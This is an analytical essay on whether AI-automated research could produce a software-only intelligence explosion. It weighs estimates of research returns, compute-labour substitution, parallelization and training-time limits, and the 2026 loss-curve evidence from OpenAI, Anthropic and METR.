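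### How close the efficiency condition is

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in inference costs, because cheaper inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among estimates for language-model pretraining, image classification and the language-model changes whose gain does not depend on scale. The average is 0.92, so $r_E$ is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

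This estimate is only just above the threshold, and small choices in the analysis can move it below. Efficiency growth of 0.92 is about 2.5-fold a year, while the break-even rate is about 2.4-fold. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate, which is far lower than the others, would raise $r_E$ to about 1.26. The inference figure, which has the most weight, comes from only 35 price records.

Estimating the capability returns requires a measure of how much research AI can do, and Tadepalli uses the time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of research hours in tasks longer than $T$ is proportional to $T^{-k}$. METR has timed people on 96 of the tasks it uses to test models, and fitting the longer tasks gives $k = 1.31$. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the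 work that only people could do before.

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate $g_h$ of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli credits software with 46 percent of this growth ($s$ in the formula). The formula then gives capability returns of 3.45.

Compute's share of past progress enters the conditions only here, and it matters little. With everything else unchanged, software's share would have to fall from 46 percent to about 13 percent before the capability returns dropped below 1. Even if compute drove 80 percent of the growth in time horizons, the returns would be 1.5.

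The fit for $k$ is a bigger weakness. Only 15 of the timed tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four gives $k = 0.52$ and capability returns of about 1.4. Real research projects often take weeks or months, so the formula assumes that a pattern among short tasks continues well beyond the data.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence.

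| | Main estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws, a finding Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49 percent.

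The 49 percent is the share of draws that led to an explosion, from ranges he chose to span the evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of one. He thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability. A different but reasonable range for efficiency growth would produce a different share. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did.

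Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing the growth of research inputs would remove 11 percent, and knowing software's share of growth in time horizons would remove 1 percent. Knowing all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove 24 percent. Better measurements of efficiency at the frontier would therefore reduce this uncertainty far more than another estimate of how past progress divides between compute and software.

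Passing the threshold would not guarantee a dramatic speed-up, either. In Tadepalli's model, returns of 1.07 mean that, in the long run, each doubling of cumulative research makes progress only about 5 percent faster. For progress to become ten times faster, cumulative research would have to grow by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Progress would be accelerating by the formal definition, but people outside the laboratory might not notice. An explosion that fits many years of progress into one needs returns well above 1, a large initial jump, or both.

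### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's data come from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the inference prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates start in 2012. A ratio of growth rates is reliable only if both rates cover the same years, and the laboratories were probably hiring at a different pace before ChatGPT.

He also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so the model can't describe a laboratory that has automated everything. In the model, an AI system that became much better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. Some forecasters expect this skill, called research taste, to drive an explosion, and if they are right, the model understates the chance of one. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the usual equation, noting that a huge number of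 mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

All these models make a risky extrapolation to a much larger workforce. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, while growth in an explosion would be many times faster. A training run, for example, takes months whether 1,000 or 20 million researchers are waiting for it. Eth and Davidson think a laboratory could shorten its training runs as algorithms improve. It would then have to use some of its software gains for speed instead of better models. Davidson and Houlden found that including this trade-off barely changed their results.

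The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He does give a growth rate for research inputs that includes it, 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Dividing by the higher rate lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. With a fixed stock of chips, experiment compute would stop growing.

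## Whether finding better algorithms needs more compute

Estimates of r, the returns to software research, come from years in which laboratories added chips as well as researchers. In a software-only explosion, only the number of researchers would grow. Machine learning researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If a laboratory ran millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, many of them might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

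AI researchers could speed up progress for a while by planning experiments more carefully and wasting fewer of them. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once planning is as good as it can be, progress on fixed hardware would slow down. The slowdown might come after a small speed-up or a very large one, depending on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

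### The elasticity formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI research:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is research effort, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The formula takes a kind of average of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how far the scarcer input holds the average down. When σ is close to 0, effort depends only on the scarcer input. When σ is very large, a laboratory can make up for any shortage of one input with more of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. (The σ in Tadepalli's model measures something else, how easily work on one research task replaces work on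 another.)

The table shows the speed of progress relative to today's, calculated from the formula with compute fixed, equal weights on the two inputs, and progress proportional to research effort.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
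| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

Below 1 there is a maximum speed, which no number of AI researchers can exceed. Above 1 there isn't.

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the growth equation used to estimate r and ask under what conditions software progress would keep accelerating if compute stayed fixed.

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r > 1. Fixed compute makes no difference in the long run.
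- If σ equals 1, the condition is $(1-\gamma)\,r > 1$. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise above its ceiling, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. It could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. A fixed human staff could then have caused an explosion without any AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

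A σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large speed-up. If software's share of past progress is 46 percent, fitting ten years of progress into one year would require software research to run 22 times faster. That speed-up is possible at a σ of 0.83, but it would take about 350,000 times as much thinking.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. For a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula gives

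$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. With 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, they estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, laboratories use about 28 percent more compute per employee. On this estimate thinking and compute are good substitutes, and an explosion on fixed hardware is possible.

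Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the models. The research input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the experiments and the training runs more effective by the same factor. Adding training compute to the equation lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

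The two versions use different prices for compute. The first uses the price of a FLOP, which fell a great deal relative to wages. Laboratories shifted their budgets towards compute, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

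Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for raw compute. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ roughly unchanged.

The data are also poor, especially for research compute. Laboratories don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research as on final training runs. The two may differ because the news report counted many unreleased models as training. A wrong ratio would change only the constant in the equation if the true ratio stayed the same over time. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is too high if research compute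 grew more slowly than training compute.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier version. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so some of the very close fit (the equation explains 98 percent of the variation) is simply a result of the arithmetic. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

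The other inputs involve guesswork too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute results vary more than that suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could be below 1. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it is 0.89, below the threshold. Even at 0.89, the ceiling would be high, at about 300 times today's speed with equal weights.

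Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe these findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are both among the co-authors.

### Counting compute as a research input

Ho and Whitfill took a middle course and assumed that σ is exactly 1. They used OpenAI's compute spending, which grew by 1.3 natural-log units a year, and its staff, which grew by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending. With software efficiency growing by 1.1 a year, the returns are

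$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is already slightly below 1, even before accounting for fixed compute. In a software-only explosion, only thinking would grow, and it has a weight of one third, so the effective returns fall about threefold, to 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are based on published papers, fall by the same factor, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision.

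This conclusion doesn't depend much on how fast software has improved. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, the effective returns would be about 0.66, and they would pass 1 only if software had improved more than 30-fold a year. The conclusion depends much more on σ, because the threefold cut disappears in the long run if σ is above 1. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem far more mildly, cutting their estimate of r by a quarter.

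Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They warn that few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test algorithms at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues list cheaper options. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

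Cunningham and colleagues also avoid σ by asking how much research productivity rises when models improve. If experiments are a bottleneck, better models will raise productivity only a little. In their rough calculation, the feedback loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated. But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

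### How much compute past discoveries took

Josephson and colleagues looked at the history of particular algorithms and found that changes that help mainly at large scale gave by far the largest gains. Josephson concludes that laboratories needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the most important algorithms, which would make a software-only explosion harder.

That conclusion combines two claims, that an algorithm needs a large model to be useful and that researchers need a large model to find it. The first can be true without the second, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the preprint behind Josephson's article, acknowledges that researchers may often find such algorithms in small experiments. The transformer is the clearest case. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer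 paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H800 chip could do that many operations in about eleven hours at its peak speed, so almost any laboratory could now run the experiments behind the largest algorithmic gain on record.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made similar estimates for 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same calculations more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

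These counts probably understate the compute that discovery takes. Barnett counted the experiments in each published paper, so failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale are missing. He also left out innovations that companies keep secret and everything developed for training after pretraining. He gave each innovation equal weight, so the half that took less compute could account for much less than half of the gain. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their compute use, and many could have managed with less.

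The compute used to develop an innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the growth. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, so a leading laboratory would have enough compute to develop hundreds of them. At the same growth rate, the median innovation would take as much compute as Grok 4's training run almost seven years later.

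A laboratory with fixed chips could therefore make some progress before its experiments needed more compute than it had. How much depends on whether the trend reflects the compute that discoveries require or only the compute that researchers had available. If it reflects what discoveries require, the laboratory would reach its limit after about seven years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, which an explosion could produce in months.

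### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson argues in a research note for Forethought that a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop a software-only explosion in its early stages. Economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. Epoch AI had cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to about sixfold. Davidson points out that such estimates usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He is right that this makes them weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher.

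His positive case is that AI research offers ways to save compute that a factory doesn't have.

**Learning from smaller experiments.** Davidson argues that AI researchers could extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's chips. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of 3.3-fold for the stock and 4-fold to 5-fold for training runs, which would mean that the number of these experiments fell by about 18 to 34 percent a year. Individual laboratories may have lost less, because they took a growing share of the chips. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may be large enough to reveal algorithms that need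 scale, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not keep making its small experiments larger.

The tests in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* show how small experiments can mislead. The preprint gives results for two model sizes, while Josephson's article gave only one. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
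|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (represent each token's position) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention and expected the combined changes to help almost twice as much as they did in the larger model. Testing both sizes shows whether each gain grows or shrinks with model size, which gives some basis for extrapolation. But these runs stopped after 50,000 steps, and full training takes about 600,000.

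Smarter researchers could pick the experiments that teach them the most and stop the others early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. If that is right, a ceiling of about sixfold is too low, since AI systems could be better than the best employee, but eight guesses are weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This supports Davidson on the direction of change, but it doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save.

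**More efficient code.** AI systems could also make the same experiments run faster. FlashAttention cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 in the larger of the two models above, without changing the calculations. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed during pretraining, so even perfect code would make pretraining only three to seven times faster. Experiments could speed up somewhat more, because chips often sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs or decide what to run next. Agents that work around the clock could recover much of that time, but this would be a one-time gain.

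**Cheaper experiments from better algorithms.** Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, not FLOP. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both research inputs would then grow with software efficiency, and the condition for an explosion would return to r > 1, whatever the value of σ. This argument holds if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative. If researchers need experiments close in size to the best current model, the number they can run doesn't rise, and σ matters again. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over a similar question, which can't be answered from their data.

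The evidence on discovery favours Davidson's view for the early part of an explosion, because researchers found the transformer and many other important algorithms with little compute. It favours that view less later on, once AI researchers have learned what they can from small experiments.

Davidson guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. He says the value within that range makes little difference until thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. The formula supports this only roughly, because a thousand times the thinking makes progress 10 times faster at σ = 0.83 and 32 times faster at σ = 1.

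Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That would take a fivefold speed-up if software normally improves 10-fold a year, and more than a tenfold speed-up if it normally improves 3-fold. Under the manufacturing estimate, such an explosion would be barely possible in the first case and impossible in the second. Anson Ho, who is less optimistic about extra thinking, puts the chance of a similar explosion at about 15 percent.

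### Dividing the work

Even with enough chips for every experiment, millions of researchers might not be able to work usefully at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one idea. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

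The usual growth equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements in sequence. He therefore caps effective research effort at the amount that existing tools and organisation can absorb.

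An explosion then depends on how quickly the capacity to absorb research grows. If this capacity keeps up with the number of AI researchers, r > 1 is still enough for an explosion. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Estimates of r above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though estimates below 1 would still count against one.

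AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may explore fewer directions than a much smaller group of people. Trammell thinks fine-tuning could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

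Nobody has measured the limit. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small GPT model train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how far better coordination tools move that point. Until someone runs such a test, his argument is a reason to be less sure of the timing of an explosion, but it doesn't include an estimate of the delay.

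### The time a training run takes

Time is a separate limit, because some calculations have to wait for others. Each step of training starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a sequence of dependent steps. If a discovery requires ten week-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, it takes ten weeks however many researchers work on it.

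By Barnett's figures for 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Those chips would need almost twelve days at peak speed, or more than five weeks at 30 percent of peak. With 100,000 H100s, the same work would take less than three hours at peak speed if it divided perfectly among the chips. A laboratory with a large cluster could therefore greatly shorten many experiments before it reached the limit.

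The final training run is harder to shorten, because it already uses a large part of the cluster. On fixed hardware, cutting a three-month run to one week means using about a thirteenth of the compute, so software would first have to improve about 13-fold for the shorter run to produce an equally good model. In an explosion of five orders of magnitude, that is a little over a fifth of the total gain on a log scale. Run length would therefore slow an explosion but not necessarily stop it. The delay would be greatest at the start, before laboratories had made the software gains that allow shorter runs.

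Some improvements don't have to wait for a new model. If a laboratory finds a faster way to run its existing AI researchers, it can immediately run more of them on the same chips while the next training run continues.

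## Whether compute or software caused the 2026 speed-up

The estimates of r come from years in which people did the research. In 2026 AI agents were doing a growing part of it, and progress at OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have sped up. The speed-up is early evidence that the feedback loop works if AI help caused it, but one more case of progress following compute if larger training runs did. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have published enough to show that something changed, but most of the figures that would show the cause are still secret.

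### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and average the results over the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's code is about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. That means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent.

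Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had listed, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

The factor of seven is imprecise. METR has since said the decline became four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep line also covers less than a year. But the change is visible without any fitting, because the loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

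### Why steady compute growth doesn't explain it

If effective compute grows at a constant rate $g$, the scaling law gives the speed at which the loss falls:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\,g\,(L - L_{\infty})$$

The loss gets closer to its floor each year, so the right-hand side shrinks. With steady growth in compute, the loss curve should therefore gradually flatten. For the loss to fall seven times faster with the same kind of model, $g$ would have to rise at least sevenfold. If OpenAI's training compute had been growing 5-fold a year, its growth would have had to rise to about 90,000-fold a year.

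That is impossible, so either compute wasn't growing steadily before 2026 or something other than compute changed. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on how much a tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss on this test. One rough estimate, based on the exponent of 0.054 from the 2020 scaling-law study, is a fall of about 0.11. Another comes from GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute but has a loss only 0.028 below GPT-4o's.

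| Loss removed by ten times the effective compute | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (2020 exponent) | 1.6-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| 0.028 (GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o) | 6-fold a year | 370,000-fold a year |

In the first row, the period before 2026 is the strange one. Training compute growing 5-fold a year and software improving 3-fold a year would normally give about 15-fold growth a year, so OpenAI was far behind the trend before 2026 and then moved a little ahead of it. In the second row, OpenAI's growth was somewhat slow before 2026 and then implausibly fast, so either the new models must have been much better designed or trained, or the test must be misleading.

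Neither estimate is good. The 2020 exponent comes from ordinary web text and much smaller models. GPT-4.5 seems to have been inefficient for its size, so the second row probably understates the effect of compute. The true figure is therefore probably above 0.028 and closer to the first row, though the sevenfold change needs an explanation under either estimate.

### Three explanations

One possible cause is that AI systems had become good enough to speed up pretraining research. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If AI help is the cause, the 2026 models should have a lower loss than older methods would reach with the same FLOP, and the gap should keep widening as each model helps build the next.

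The timing fits this explanation poorly. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that better algorithms take three to six months to show up in pretraining. A break in February 2026 would then reflect research from about August to November 2025, when AI agents were weaker. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, after the break. AI could still have made smaller contributions before then.

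Another forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that they couldn't yet use in a large run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. gw infers that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for another large run, since outside estimates usually put those at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

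A backlog of that size could explain the break. Two years of ordinary progress, with compute growing 5-fold and software 3-fold each year, would multiply effective compute by about 225. By the two estimates in the table, that would lower the loss by between 0.07 and about 0.25. The steep line implies a fall of about 0.12 over nine months, which is within that range. Ordinary human research and a delayed increase in compute could therefore produce the break without any help from AI.

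OpenAI did scale up pretraining for GPT-4.5, so that model is an exception to gw's history. But it also supports the idea of catching up, because GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss. The first part of the steep decline therefore only recovered a level that OpenAI had reached in February 2025. GPT-5.5 may have reached that level with much less compute, which would be a real software gain, but the graph can't show whether it did.

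The third explanation is that the measurement is misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

The curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is averaged per token, so it rises when a tokenizer splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.00. That would hide more than four years of progress at the old rate and make the curve look flatter before 2026 than it was. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss started falling quickly in 2026.

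The other problem is that the test consists only of code. If OpenAI put more code into the training mix, the loss on code would fall even if the models had not improved as much at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains.

Vladimir Ivanov tested this objection on models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text published after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which one he used. This makes the choice of code less worrying, but it doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's own training mix, because his sample contains no closed models.

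| Explanation | Loss at the same training compute | Other laboratories | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted software gains | Falls faster than in the past | Similar breaks wherever AI does much of the research | The decline stays steep or gets steeper |
| Delayed scale-up and saved-up research | Falls once, by about two years' worth of progress | No similar break where pretraining kept growing | The decline slows once OpenAI has caught up |
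| Measurement artefact | Depends on the test text | No break on other text or other companies' tests | The decline has no clear relation to capability |

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage notes. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

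This roughly fits gw's explanation, because a laboratory without a backlog should have a smoother curve. If AI help were the only cause, Anthropic's curve should show at least as clear a break as OpenAI's, since METR credits AI with a large speed-up at Anthropic. But a small test set or a delay at one company can't easily explain a faster decline at both. Most of the extra steepness at OpenAI probably came from catching up, and some smaller change probably affected both companies.

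Pachocki proposed limits on AI development that laboratories would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for such a limit. According to oaoage, these are that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, that a laboratory can move the number by changing how it trains or tests, and that a cap would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov illustrates the second problem with the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

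### Loss sped up but benchmark scores did not

Capability indexes don't show the speed-up one might expect if pretraining had suddenly improved much faster. In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR report no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. OpenAI's record fits that, with a rise of about 13 points a year from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, slightly below the frontier trend of 16.6.

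According to Techkoll, the researchers' explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a long chain of thought. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's gains would then have come mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the total pace stayed about the same. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less than its full reports.

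Ivanov's data give a rough idea of the size of each contribution. He fitted the capability scores of his 19 models to their base models' loss and their release dates. With the loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with public weights. So about half of the progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss. He isn't sure that this holds for closed models, and the sample covers only January 2025 to July 2026.

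dprkay suggests that the indexes may tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. If so, a steady index is weaker evidence of a steady pace of progress. Still, a break in the loss trend without a break in the capability trend is poor evidence that OpenAI's research as a whole sped up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for a speed-up in capability comes from Anthropic. In its assessment of 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help. METR had access to internal data, including unreleased models, and spoke to Anthropic's researchers. But METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

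dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways to see what else would fit. The points fit quite well if progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and then continued 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos gives 1.69 times. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay's own view is that progress is now about twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

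METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but that may not rule out a one-time jump in the size of a model. dprkay finds it hard not to assume such a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. Other causes are also possible. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

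### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account of Anthropic's break in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still active after METR's assessment. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the capability frontier had already sped up by about 90 percent beginning in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled.

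If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, on top of the one from reinforcement learning, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. But each company sped up only once, by about twofold, and at different times. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the Anthropic break isn't just large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later than at OpenAI. Nobody proposed AI coding agents as the cause of the 2024 break, because they were not good enough then.

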